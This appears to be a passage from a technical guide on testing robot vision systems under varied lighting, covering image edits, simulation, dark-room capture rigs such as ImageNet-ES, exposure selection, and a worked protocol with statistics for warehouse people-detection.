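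The lighting trials only changed the light to red, green or blue, so they didn't cover dim light, glare or a lamp in a new position. The edits also left the shadows unchanged. If a robot has two cameras, their images are edited separately, so an added object may differ in shape or position between them.

Someone testing an object detector can leave out steps 2 and 3. Majumdar and colleagues need the anomaly score because they can't tell from a single image whether a robot arm will complete its task. Editing a photograph to make the light blue doesn't move the person in it, so the tester can run the detector on the edited image and check whether it still draws the right box around that person.

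### Metamorphic tests need no new labels

Software testers use metamorphic testing when they can't easily say what the correct output is but know how the output should respond to a change in the input. For example, a detector must report the same objects after a modest change in light.

The tester can start with thousands of unlabelled photographs from the robot's logs. Software brightens or darkens each one slightly, runs the detector on both versions and reports every difference in its output. If the detector finds a person in the original and nobody in the darker copy, at least one output is wrong.

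Hendrycks and Dietterich included a measure of this kind in their companion test, ImageNet-P, though they don't call it metamorphic. They turned each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 images. In the brightness sequences, each image differs slightly from the one before. For $m$ sequences of $n$ images, the flip probability is

$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{\text{neighbouring pairs with different answers}}{m\,(n-1)}$$

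A sequence of $n$ images contains $n-1$ neighbouring pairs, so 200 sequences of 31 images give 6,000 comparisons. If the classifier's label changes in 90 of them, the flip probability is 1.5%.

This number can make a robot's detector look better than it is. If the detector loses a person at the tenth of 31 images and never finds them again, that counts as one change in 30 comparisons, or 3%, although the detector missed the person in 22 images. Comparing every image with the original, as Hendrycks and Dietterich do for their noise sequences, gives 73%. Both figures are useful because the first detects flicker, which disturbs a tracker, and the second detects lasting losses.

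With a detector, the tester also has to decide when two boxes count as the same detection. A reasonable rule requires the same class and an overlap of at least half, measured by intersection over union. It also helps to compare confidence scores. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop from 0.95 to 0.55 goes unnoticed, although it is much more worrying than a drop from 0.52 to 0.49, which counts as a failure.

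Metamorphic tests check whether a detector's results are consistent across versions of an image, not whether they are correct. A detector that misses a person in dark clothing in every version passes, and so does one that reports a reflection as a person every time. The rule that results should stay the same also stops applying once the change is so strong that nobody could make out the person. Metamorphic tests are therefore good for finding suspicious images with little effort, but someone still has to label some of the images to measure a miss rate.

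### What editing cannot do to a finished image

Corruptions, edits and metamorphic tests mostly start from photographs that have already lost some information in the camera's processing. In the pixel model, suppose that $k \cdot L \cdot E$ is 500. A white sign with reflectance 0.8 should have a value of 400 and a pale box with reflectance 0.6 a value of 300, but the camera stores both as 255. With half the light, a real camera at the same exposure would record 200 and 150, and the box would stand out from the sign. If a tester instead halves the brightness of the stored image, both values become about 128 and the box still can't be distinguished from the sign.

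Darkening a photograph with an edit also leaves it with too little noise. With a tenth of the light, a pixel that collected 1,000 electrons would collect 100, and its random variation would rise from about 3% of the signal to 10%. Dividing the pixel value by ten divides the noise as well, so the variation stays at 3%. Pais and colleagues avoided this by starting from raw sensor images.

Other effects depend on things outside the photograph, such as dust on the lens when the sun is low, or the distance between the lamp and the camera when reflective strips light up at night. An editing program can account for these only if the tester supplies the details.

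Editing with a generative model is worse, because it can hide the lost detail. When darkening a washed-out doorway, the model may add a plausible sleeve where the original had only white pixels. The detector then finds a person whom the robot's camera would not have recorded, and the robot passes a test it should fail. Edits are safest when they need only the detail the camera captured, as with a slight colour cast or moderate dimming with added noise. Other changes require simulated light or a real camera, which is why Baek and colleagues rephotographed their test pictures with the room lights on and off and at many camera settings.

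### Rendered scenes

A rendered scene starts from 3D models of the room, the objects and the lights. Rendering software calculates how light travels from each light source to each surface and on to a virtual camera. The tester can lower the sun by five degrees, make the floor wet or put reflective strips on the worker without changing anything else. Because the software places every object, it can also generate the correct label and bounding box for each one.

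In 2021, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues released 3DB, an open-source framework that tests image classifiers on simulated scenes rendered in Blender. The user supplies 3D objects and backgrounds and chooses which properties to vary, such as the object's orientation, its surface texture or the lighting. 3DB renders the combinations, runs the classifier on them and records which ones it gets wrong. The team also rebuilt some of the scenes in a real room, where the classifier's successes and failures mostly matched those in simulation.

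Robot developers more often use a full simulator, which also calculates how the robot moves. A current example is NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, which Kim (2026) used in *ROBOGATE* to test control software for robot arms. Some of Kim's scenarios vary the lighting between 200 and 2,000 lux, tilt the camera by up to 5 degrees or change the table's texture.

To produce the image a camera would take at 200 lux, a simulator has to model the camera as well as the light. A renderer calculates clean light, so testers have to add the sensor's noise, its maximum pixel value, its auto exposure and the scatter in its lens. Otherwise, the dim scenes will look like slightly darker versions of the bright ones. Kim's set-up captures the image from the simulator's screen at 256 by 256 pixels, and the description mentions no sensor model. Many rendering programs' standard materials can be matte, glossy or transparent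 but don't reflect light back to its source, so reflective strips may stay grey even next to the robot's lamp.

Simulated scenes also take a lot of work to build. Majumdar and colleagues estimate that an accurate simulator for camera-based control in a new place can take months. Dünkel and colleagues note that each class of object needs its own 3D model and that snow and other weather are very hard to render. A warehouse with three or four important object classes and no weather is one of the easier places to simulate.

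### Searching for the boundary between success and failure

Even a fast simulator can't try every combination of eight conditions. ROBOGATE therefore searches in two stages, and the second focuses on conditions where the robot sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Runs under conditions where it always succeeds or always fails add little information about where the boundary between success and failure is.

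In the first stage, Kim spread 20,000 simulated pick-and-place attempts evenly over the range of each condition, half on each of two robot arms. One arm, a Franka Panda with a two-fingered gripper, succeeded in 33% of its attempts. The software then divided the range of each continuous condition into ten equal bins and kept those in which this arm succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. In the second stage, Kim ran another 10,000 attempts in the region where the kept ranges overlap, with extra attempts for heavy, slippery objects. The arm succeeded in 64% of attempts there.

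Finally, Kim fitted a logistic regression, a formula that converts conditions into a probability of success. With friction $\mu$ and mass $m$ in kilograms, success and failure are equally likely at

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}$$

The robot is more likely than not to succeed if the friction is above this value. The formula gives 0.43 for an object of 0.1 kilograms and 0.82 for an object of 1 kilogram. The figure in Kim's text for the 1-kilogram object is 0.62, so one of the two figures is wrong.

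The second stage improved the predictions only slightly. Given a random failed attempt and a random successful one, a model trained on both stages gives the failed one the higher risk 78% of the time, compared with 75% for a model trained on the first stage alone. Kim reports the same 75% for even sampling with the full number of attempts, so it's unclear whether anyone ran that comparison. The search took less than 14 hours on one graphics card, much less time than 30,000 real attempts would take.

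This search varied eight properties of the task, such as friction, mass and size, but not light. The method would work for light too. Suppose a detector finds a simulated person in 20% of runs with the sun less than 5 degrees above the horizon, in 45% between 5 and 10 degrees, in 65% between 10 and 15, and in over 90% above 15. The second stage would then concentrate on sun angles from 5 to 15 degrees.

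When testing how well a robot detects people, the tester should search near the required recall instead of near 50%, because a robot that finds only half the people in front of it is far from acceptable. If the required recall is 99%, the angle at which the detector just meets it may be 30 degrees, and finding that angle takes many more runs because failures are rare there.

The other weakness is that each bin averages over all the remaining conditions. Suppose a quarter of the simulated people wear a vest, a quarter of the floors are wet, and in low sun the detector misses everyone with a vest on a wet floor but nobody else. Those cases make up one in sixteen of the low-sun runs, so the low-sun bin still shows 94% success and the second stage skips it. A search over pairs or triples of conditions would find the problem.

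### Octo-Small failed in every kind of light

Kim also ran seven control networks through a fixed set of 68 scenarios in the simulator. One of them was Octo-Small, a small general-purpose network for robot arms. Its results in the lighting scenarios look alarming:

| Scenarios | Successes |
|---|---|
| Low lighting | 0 of 3 |
| Randomised lighting | 0 of 10 |
| Standard lighting | 0 of 7 |
| All 68 scenarios | 0 of 68 |

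Octo-Small's error rate is 100% with or without the change in light, so the test couldn't measure any effect of light. The top two rows alone therefore don't show that the model can't cope with changes in light. Its sensitivity, which is the change in the error rate when one condition changes, is zero, but that doesn't show that it is robust to dim light either, because the error rate was already too high to rise.

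The other six networks also failed all 68 scenarios. One was NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, which succeeded in 97.65% of attempts in a different simulator after training on tasks from that simulator. Kim attributes its failure to differences in rendering, physics and objects between the two simulators. That is plausible, but the comparison changed all three at once, so it can't separate their effects. Kim is also inconsistent about what changed, writing in one place that the environment and camera stayed the same and in another that they differed.

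A fault in the test set-up could explain the results equally well. Kim rules this out because a scripted controller passed all 68 scenarios, but such controllers usually get the objects' positions straight from the simulator. If this one did, its success shows that the tasks are possible, but not that the camera images reached the networks correctly or that the software converted the networks' outputs into the right movements.

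There are other reasons for caution. Kim works for the company behind ROBOGATE. The paper also reports Octo-Small's collisions inconsistently, giving 8 in one table and listing collisions that add up to 14 in another. Nobody has yet compared the simulated failures with a real robot's, though Kim plans 500 real attempts.

A tester can avoid the Octo-Small problem by running the ordinary condition first. If the detector finds nearly everyone under simulated ceiling lamps, a lower detection rate in simulated low sun is evidence that the change in light affects it. If it already misses many people under the lamps, the tester should find out why before changing the light.

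### Checking a simulator against a few real trials

A simulator can be imperfect as long as the tester knows where it is wrong. To find out, the team needs to run some real trials in conditions it can also rebuild in the simulator, with the same distances, lamps and clothing.

It helps to compare the real and simulated images before comparing the detector's results on them. The tester can place a grey card and a white board in both scenes and check whether their pixel values, noise and share of saturated pixels match. If the white board saturates only in the real images, the simulator's exposure model needs work before it is worth running the detector.

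The two measures that Majumdar and colleagues used for edited photographs also suit a simulator. Suppose a team makes 20 real approaches in each of six conditions:

| Condition | Simulated recall | Real recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling lamps, dark coat | 98% | 95% |
| Wet floor, reflective vest | 95% | 90% |
| Full reflective workwear, robot's lamp on | 92% | 40% |
| Night lighting, dark coat | 90% | 80% |
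| Glass door, dark coat | 85% | 85% |
| Low sun, white clothing | 70% | 55% |

The simulator is quite good in five conditions and useless in the sixth, the workwear. Across all six, the average error is 14 points and the agreement in order is 0.6. Without the workwear, the average error falls to 7 points and the agreement rises to 0.9. Real recall with the workwear is so far below simulated recall that chance can't explain the gap. The likely cause is a fabric model without retroreflection.

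The simulator predicted little trouble with the workwear, so the team would have missed this if it had run real trials only where the simulator predicted trouble. Some real trials should therefore cover conditions that the simulator predicts will be easy, especially those with reflective strips, mirrors, glass or direct sun, where a small error in the simulated optics can change the whole image.

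After correcting the simulated fabric, the team needs new trials with different distances or garments, because a simulator adjusted to match these 20 approaches could still be wrong about others. If the simulator still can't reproduce the reflective strips, the team can keep using it for the other conditions and test reflective clothing only with the real robot.

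## Tests with real cameras under controlled light

A test with a real camera records the noise, saturated pixels and automatic exposure that editing programs and simulators have to estimate. Researchers usually run these tests in a dark room where they control every lamp. The camera and the object stay in place while a computer steps through combinations of lamp and camera settings, so only the light and the exposure change between pictures.

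### ImageNet-ES: 202,000 photographs of a screen

Baek and colleagues built a rig of this kind to make the ImageNet-ES dataset. They displayed 2,000 ordinary photographs from 200 classes on a large screen and photographed each one with two ceiling lamps on and then off. In each light, the camera took five pictures with auto exposure, then one at each of several combinations of manual settings. There were 64 combinations for half of the photographs and 27 for the other half, which brought the total to 202,000 pictures.

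The rig waited one second after each change of camera setting, seven seconds after each change of light and ten seconds after each new photograph. It also logged every picture. Software then cropped each picture to show only the photograph, and three people checked the results.

The 27 settings combine three gains (ISO 250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter times (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second) and three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16). The brightest combination has about 160,000 times the exposure of the darkest, so some of the pictures are almost entirely black or entirely white. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that the grid of 64 settings covers ISO 200 to 12,800, while a collection of ordinary photographs from Flickr covers only 50 to 3,200. The average error rate over all settings is therefore not a realistic estimate for a working robot.

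The table shows how often four of the tested classifiers gave the right label.

| Classifier | Original photographs | Auto exposure | Average of 27 manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 (small) | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h (large) | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g (largest) | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

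With the best camera setting, EfficientNet-B0 did better than OpenCLIP-h did with auto exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many parameters. This is promising for robots with small onboard computers, but Baek and colleagues found the best setting by looking at the test results, which a robot can't do.

Auto exposure did worse than the average manual setting for 8 of the 11 classifiers tested, even though that average includes the pictures that were almost entirely black or white. Part of the reason may be that auto exposure is tuned for human viewers. A bright screen in a dark room is also hard for it to handle, because if much of the frame is dark, the camera brightens the whole picture and may wash out the screen.

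Switching the ceiling lamps on or off changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points with auto exposure, but by up to 18.2 points at one manual setting. These figures probably understate the effect of room light on ordinary objects, because the test images were shown on a screen, which produces its own light. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that a flat screen can't show how light interacts with solid objects.

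### Training on the captured pictures

Baek and colleagues also tested whether training on such pictures helps a classifier recognize objects in them. They trained ResNet-50 further on ordinary photographs, then repeated the training with half of the photographs replaced by pictures from the rig. Its accuracy on new pictures from the rig rose from 49.6% to 55.8%, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed about the same.

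Training on digitally altered images was less useful. AugMix and DeepAugment, two methods that distort training images heavily, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on the rig's pictures from 50.4% to 49.1%. A team that tested only on artificial corruptions would have thought its classifier was ready for bad light.

The gain of about six points from real captures is much smaller than the 30-point difference between an average setting and the best one for the same network. Some of that gain may be specific to the rig, because the training and test pictures came from the same screen and camera. A robot team that trains on its own captures should therefore test on captures from a different day and, if possible, a different part of the building.

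### Out-of-distribution detectors and bad exposures

Out-of-distribution detection scores how much an input differs from the training data. A robot could use this score to slow down when its camera image looks unfamiliar. Developers have mostly built these methods to detect new classes, such as a dog in a warehouse. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) reports little consensus on how to treat covariate shift, where known classes look different from the training data.

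Baek and colleagues ran several detectors on ordinary photographs of known classes, pictures of unknown textures, and pictures from ImageNet-ES. The detectors separated the first two groups quite well, but the scores for the ImageNet-ES pictures were spread across the whole range, from clearly familiar to clearly foreign. Any rule that treats all the ImageNet-ES pictures as familiar, or all as foreign, will therefore make many mistakes.

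It isn't obvious whether a detector should treat a dim picture of a known object as familiar. Some tests count every such picture as familiar, including the "full-spectrum" tests that *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes. Under another definition, which Baek and colleagues also tried, the detector should accept the pictures that the classifier labels correctly and reject the others. This definition suits a robot better, because a dim image is harmless if the robot still recognises the person in it.

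By that definition, the older methods did better than the newer ones. The oldest uses the classifier's highest softmax confidence as its score, which tended to rise with accuracy, as it should. ViM, a newer method that was the best of the five at detecting new classes, accepted many pictures that the classifier got wrong. Its scores rose sharply at the settings where accuracy was close to zero, so a robot that relied on ViM might treat the images it classifies worst as the most reliable.

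Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, tested whether detectors can still spot unknown classes when the images of known and unknown classes are equally degraded. They used 15 digital corruptions at the highest severity, not real captures. The table gives the chance that a method rates a random image of an unknown class as less familiar than a random image of a known class, so guessing would score 50%.

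| Method | Undamaged images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest confidence | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| KNN (compares with stored training images) | 75.9% | 37.8% |
| ViM (uses stored training statistics) | 87.6% | 30.3% |
| DART (the new method) | 96.1% | 89.1% |

On corrupted images, KNN and ViM did worse than guessing. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because the stored information no longer matches what the network produces from a corrupted image.

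DART avoids stored training data. It keeps two running averages of the network's internal description of recent images, one for those it takes to be known classes and one for the rest, and updates both as new images arrive. If $d_{\text{known}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$ are an image's distances from the two averages, its score is

$$1 - \frac{d_{\text{known}}}{d_{\text{known}} + d_{\text{new}}}$$

An image at a distance of 2 from the first average and 6 from the second scores 0.75 and counts as probably known. A change in the light shifts both averages.

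This is a sensible idea, but half of the images in the main tests belonged to unknown classes, far more than a warehouse robot would meet. Lee and colleagues report that the method still works when only 1% are unknown, if the two averages have good starting values. DART also detects only whether an object belongs to an unknown class. It may correctly identify a badly lit person as belonging to a known class while the classifier labels that person "pallet".

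### Lens: choosing the exposure by the classifier's confidence

If one exposure gives a right answer and another a wrong one, a robot might take several and choose between them. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, proposed a simple way to choose, which they call Lens. The camera photographs the scene at each setting $p$ in a list, the classifier labels every picture $x_p$, and Lens keeps the picture with the highest confidence:

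$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \max_c \; \text{softmax}\bigl(f(x_p)\bigr)_c$$

Here $f(x_p)$ is the classifier's raw output and $c$ runs over the classes. Lens needs no labels and no further training.

To test it on objects that don't glow, they made a second dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse. They printed 1,000 of the photographs on A4 sheets of PVC, fixed each in turn 28 centimetres from the camera, and lit it in six ways by varying the brightness of two lamps. They took five automatic and 27 manual exposures in each light, for a total of 192,000 pictures. The table shows average accuracy over 12 classifiers.

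| How the exposure was chosen | Screen (ImageNet-ES) | Prints (ImageNet-ES-Diverse) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Random manual setting | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| One fixed setting, best in hindsight | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each picture, in hindsight | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Lens beat auto exposure by about 26 points on both datasets. But on the prints it barely beat a single fixed setting, so most of its advantage there came from avoiding auto exposure rather than from adapting to each scene.

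Confidence also worked better than out-of-distribution scores for choosing the exposure. With ResNet-18 on the screen pictures, Lens reached 73.8%, while versions that used four out-of-distribution methods instead reached 47.2% to 53.4%.

Taking 27 pictures takes 2.41 seconds, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 3.6 metres in that time. Using only the 18 fastest settings cuts this to 0.16 seconds, or 24 centimetres of travel. This did not reduce accuracy on the screen, but on the prints ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 34.6% to 25.1% because the fast settings collect less light. Moving objects will also be in a different place in each picture.

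Lens fails when the classifier is confidently wrong. If three exposures of a pallet give "pallet" at 0.41, "pallet" at 0.66 and "forklift" at 0.83, Lens picks the third exposure and the pallet is classified as a forklift. Baek and colleagues name overconfidence as a limitation and cite as evidence the gap between Lens and the best choice in hindsight.

*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for reducing this problem. It keeps the exposures whose internal descriptions most resemble those of ordinary photographs, then chooses the label by a vote among them. The method scored 87.9% on the screen pictures and 67.3% on the prints, 2 to 3 percentage points above the best methods that started from Lens's choice. Im and colleagues recommend it for static scenes such as inspection. They come from the same university as the Lens team and used the same two datasets,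 so their result doesn't confirm that either dataset reflects conditions elsewhere.

Lens is harder to adapt to object detectors, which robots need. The Lens paper shows a few examples with pictures of dogs, in which Lens selects the exposure with the highest average confidence across all boxes that score above 0.6. That rule could be dangerous with several people in view. If the detector finds two people at one exposure, with scores of 0.90 and 0.65, the average is about 0.78. If it finds only the first person at another exposure, with the same score, the average is 0.90, so Lens selects the exposure that misses someone.

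Yan and colleagues train the exposure control together with the detector instead of choosing exposures by confidence at run time. They report better detection of small and distant objects in road images from Waymo, a self-driving car company. But they rescaled stored images to imitate other exposures and ignored the noise and blur already in them, so a test with live captures is still needed.

### The 2026 re-test

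In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) checked whether Lens's advantage would hold in a different rig. They printed 20 of the 1,000 photographs, chosen at random, and photographed the prints in their own dark room. A studio lamp lit each print at five power levels, from 1% to 100%. At each level, the camera took three automatic exposures and the same 27 manual exposures as in the original test.

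They did this in four versions, using two print sizes and, for each size, a wide view and a zoomed-in one. A typical photograph was about 2 centimetres wide on a white page in the small prints and about 13 centimetres wide in the large ones. They then ran the same 12 classifiers on all four sets and on the original benchmark's pictures of the same 20 photographs. The second column is calculated from the published crop sizes for one typical photograph.

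| Rig | Share of the frame that the photograph fills | Auto exposure | Lens | One fixed setting, best in hindsight | Best setting per picture, in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 0.2% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 74.6% |
| Small print, wide view | 0.3% | 53.9% | 52.3% | 55.2% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 2% | 60.9% | 59.5% | 60.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print, wide view | 10% | 86.3% | 85.1% | 86.7% | 94.7% |
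| Large print, zoomed in | 70% | 87.6% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 95.8% |

On the original pictures, Lens beat auto exposure by more than 20 points and did better with every classifier. In the four new rigs, auto exposure was ahead by 0.6 to 1.6 points, but with only 20 photographs, that difference is best treated as a tie. Lens still helped some classifiers, including EfficientNet-B0, the smallest, which did better with it in all four rigs, by 2 to 9 points. The method may therefore be worth trying on a robot with a small network.

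The first two rows suggest that Lens looked good on the original benchmark mainly because auto exposure had done unusually badly there. The new rig with small prints and a wide view was the closest copy of the original. Lens scored about the same on both (52.3% and 49.0%), as did the best fixed setting, but auto exposure's score nearly doubled, from 28.4% to 53.9%.

Yuan and colleagues give four possible reasons for the difference: poorer prints or focus in the original, the area the camera used to measure brightness, the lighting, and the camera itself. They noticed that the original pictures taken on automatic settings often look dark. A camera that sets its exposure for a large white page will make a small photograph on it too dark.

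Poor prints alone are an unlikely explanation, because they would have hurt Lens and the fixed setting too. The white page can't be the whole explanation either, since the new rig also had small photographs on white pages and its auto exposure still worked adequately. The two cameras may measure brightness differently. Settling the question would require the original uncropped pictures, which Yuan and colleagues did not have.

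They also photographed four solid objects (models of a dog, a frog and two cars) against black cloth, under weak reflected light, front light or strong backlight. Auto exposure scored 62.5% and Lens 51.4%. Four objects in three lights make only 12 scenes, so the average difference is little more than one scene per classifier. Lens may have done worse here partly because it chose from 288 settings instead of 27. If 1% of badly exposed pictures get a confident wrong label, 27 settings will usually produce no such pictures, but 288 will produce about three.

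### How much better could exposure control get?

The last column of the table shows that, for many pictures, at least one setting gave the right answer when auto exposure didn't. The difference is 20 to 25 points with the small prints and about 8 with the large ones. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that exposure control still has potential.

Part of the difference is luck, because choosing in hindsight gives the classifier 27 attempts at each picture. Random guesses among 200 classes would include the right one at least once in 27 attempts about 13% of the time. Luck could account for about 6 of the 25 points gained in the first new rig, and perhaps more, since a real classifier often switches between two or three similar classes. Most of the gain is still probably real.

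The same figure for the four solid objects, 97.9%, means very little. The classifiers had 288 attempts, and any of 118 dog breeds and related classes counted as correct for the dog. Random guesses among the 1,000 available classes would almost certainly include at least one correct answer for the dog, and would include one for a car about 97% of the time.

### A rig also measures its own set-up

Changing the print size and the zoom raised accuracy with auto exposure from 53.9% to 87.6%, using the same photographs, lamp and camera. Many tests report smaller changes from lighting. A tester who saw only the 53.9% result might blame the lighting for errors that came mostly from using a photograph 2 centimetres wide.

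The printed page corresponds to several things on a robot's site, including distance and background. A person fills one twenty-fifth as much of the image at 10 metres as at 2 metres, and a white wall behind them changes the exposure. A result for "dim light" therefore applies to a particular distance, background and camera, and is hard to interpret if the report leaves these out. Comparisons within one rig are usually more reliable than its absolute error rates. But the re-test shows that even a 20-point advantage for one method can disappear in another rig, so an important comparison is worth repeating in a second one.

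Taking real pictures also takes a lot of time. Kim, Baek and Kim (2026), in *ImageNet-sES*, describe physical recapture as costly and hard to scale. They train software to imitate each combination of light and camera settings from as few as 200 real pictures. A robotics team could extend its own captures this way, though the software would probably learn the quirks of the set-up along with the effects of light.

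### A worked protocol for one mobile robot

Suppose a robot with one front camera, half a metre above the floor, will work in the warehouse described earlier. The team wants to know how much more often the robot misses people under each condition. The team can use most of the dark-room method, although it can't turn the warehouse into a dark room.

The tester marks the floor with tape to show where the robot stands and where the person stands, at 2, 5 and 10 metres, and keeps the background the same throughout. A mannequin, like the dummies in the car tests, makes comparisons cleaner because it keeps the same pose all day. It lacks a real face and real movement, so some runs need several real people, with the robot's drive switched off.

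**Choose a reference.** Here it is a dark coat, dry concrete, ceiling lamps, a clean lens and the robot's own lamp off. Every other condition differs from the reference in one respect:

| Condition | How to create it |
|---|---|
| Dim light | Switch to the night lighting |
| Low sun | Open the west dock door when the sun is in the camera's view |
| Wet floor | Spray a measured amount of water on the concrete |
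| Glass | Stand a pane from the site's own stock beside the person |
| Reflective vest | Take a vest from the staff lockers |
| Full workwear | Use a worn set as well as a new one |
| Robot's lamp | Switch it on |
| Dusty lens | Put a clear filter with site dust on it in front of the lens |

The dusty filter needs a clean filter of the same type in all the other runs, because the glass itself also reflects light.

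The wet patch has to be larger than one might think. The camera sees the reflection of a point at height $h$ on a person at distance $D$ where the floor is

$$x = \frac{0.5\,D}{0.5 + h}$$

metres in front of it. For a head at 1.7 metres on a person 5 metres away, $x$ is about 1.1 metres. A floor sample that covers only the last metre in front of the person's feet would show little more than the reflection of their ankles. If the team wants to test a floor that the site doesn't have yet, the sample must run from about one metre in front of the camera to the person.

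The tester measures the light in two places, holding a light meter first at the person's chest, facing the robot, and then at the lens, facing the person. The chest reading shows how much light the clothing can reflect to the camera, and the lens reading shows how much light reaches the lens and may scatter inside it. Under the ceiling lamps, the readings might be 180 lux at the chest and 150 lux at the lens. With low sun behind the person, they might be 400 and 30,000. A tester who took only the chest reading might think the second condition was easier for the robot.

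The team should change one thing at a time and do the runs in random order. If it does all the reference runs in the morning and all the workwear runs in the afternoon, it can't tell whether the clothing or the change in daylight affected the results. Repeating the reference run at the start, middle and end shows whether anything else has changed, such as dust settling on the lens.

The tester can't switch the sun on and off in a random order, so low sun needs its own session. The tester takes pictures in pairs, seconds apart, one with the sun shining into the lens and one with a board shading the lens from outside the frame, and tosses a coin to decide which comes first. This works best with the sun just outside the frame. When the sun is in the frame, a board that hid it would also cover part of the view, so the tester has to compare against pictures with the dock door closed, which changes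 the background too.

Some failures occur only when two conditions are present together, so the team should also test combinations, as in the 20-run plan described earlier. An obvious combination to test is full workwear with the robot's lamp on.

**The tester should record each set-up twice.** The first recording uses auto exposure as the robot will on the job, and the tester calculates the miss rate from these pictures. For the second, the tester fixes the gain and aperture and takes nine pictures, doubling the exposure time after each one. *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (2026) describes the same nine-step series for photographing rooms with a lamp on and off. Its procedure averages two series to reduce noise, but a robot tester should not do this because the robot has to work with the noise.

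**Save everything the robot had.** For every picture, the log should contain:

- the raw sensor values as well as the finished image
- the shutter time, gain, aperture and white balance
- every box the detector produced before the threshold removed any, with its class and score
- both light readings, the time, the distance, the garment and the state of the floor

*From Cheap to Pro* (2025) also stored raw images, taken by a camera on a mobile robot in dim corridors and overexposed streets, to keep the full range of the signal. Raw files are large but manageable. A two-megapixel image with 12 bits per pixel takes 3 megabytes, so ten seconds at 30 frames per second take 900 megabytes.

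Misses under steady glare repeat from frame to frame, so those 300 frames count as little more than one observation. The team gets a new observation by setting the scene up again and having the person step out and back in. The rarer the failures, the more observations the team needs.

**The team can use the log to locate the fault.** For example, the robot might miss the person in low sun, when the coat has a pixel value of 3 in the automatic picture. If the coat rises to 24 in the fixed series at eight times the exposure, and the detector then finds the person with a score of 0.8, auto exposure caused the miss. The team can change the area the camera uses to set exposure and repeat the test. If the person blends into the background at all nine exposures, even in the raw values, the information never reached the sensor in usable form, and the remedy is a cleaner lens, a hood or another sensor.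 If the person is easy to see in the images but the detector's score is still 0.2, the detector needs better training images.

The robot stands still in all these runs, so they do not test the effects of motion blur or the tracker. The team should then drive the robot towards the mannequin at working speed, in the reference condition and in the two or three worst ones. If the robot detects the mannequin reliably when parked but loses it when moving, the team can use the saved shutter times to check whether blur is a likely cause. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot with a shutter time of 1/30 of a second moves 5 centimetres during each exposure, and vibration or a turn can blur the image far more than this forward motion does.

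## Reading the results and deciding whether to deploy

Suppose the warehouse team runs its detector on images of 10,000 people and it finds 9,586 of them, a recall of 95.9%. That looks good until the team splits the result by clothing:

| | People | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety clothing | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Other clothing | 9,800 | 9,506 | 97% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 9,586 | 95.9% |

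Only 2% of the people wear safety clothing, so they barely affect the average:

$$0.02 \times 0.40 + 0.98 \times 0.97 \approx 0.959$$

If the detector found these workers as often as everyone else, overall recall would be 97%. Missing six in ten of them lowers it by only 1.1 points.

### Results for each condition

The team should calculate the miss rate separately for each condition at a stated confidence threshold, as *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) does for groups of pedestrians. The test report should present the worst condition as prominently as the average, because recall for a worker in full workwear is 40%, not 95.9%.

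The average also depends on the mix of images. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, ran one small pedestrian detector on two selections of 200 street images from the same pool of 1,000. Its recall was 4.5% on a random selection and 12.7% on a selection meant to be harder. Hüger warns that the higher figure doesn't mean better robustness. The harder selection simply contained more people, and more images in which the detector found anyone at all. (Recall was so low throughout that these figures are no guide to a good detector.)

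Some conditions may hardly appear in the data. Hüger's pool had two night images and three with glare. Overall, his method of picking risky images worked well, as 98.5% of the images it picked showed a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34% of randomly selected images. But it picked none of the three glare images, probably because his scoring gave glare less weight than small or partly hidden people. He recommends reporting every result and stating which important conditions have too little data. If the robot's test data has only three images with low sun, reporting that they are too few to support a conclusion is much more useful than reporting 100% recall.

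Misses also differ in how dangerous they are. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an example in which a detector found five of nine objects (55.6% recall) with no false detections (100% precision). Its proposed safety score was still 0, because one missed object was a cyclist whom a collision would probably have killed. A robot team can account for this by reporting a separate figure for people in the robot's path. A single safety score shouldn't replace the separate results for each condition, because it would again combine them into one number.

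### How many trials are enough

If the true miss rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
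| 299 | just under 1% |

A robot that misses nearly one person in ten could still complete 30 trials without a miss. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut for the same problem. After $n$ operations without a given complication, where $n$ is more than 30, the upper bound on its risk is about $3/n$.

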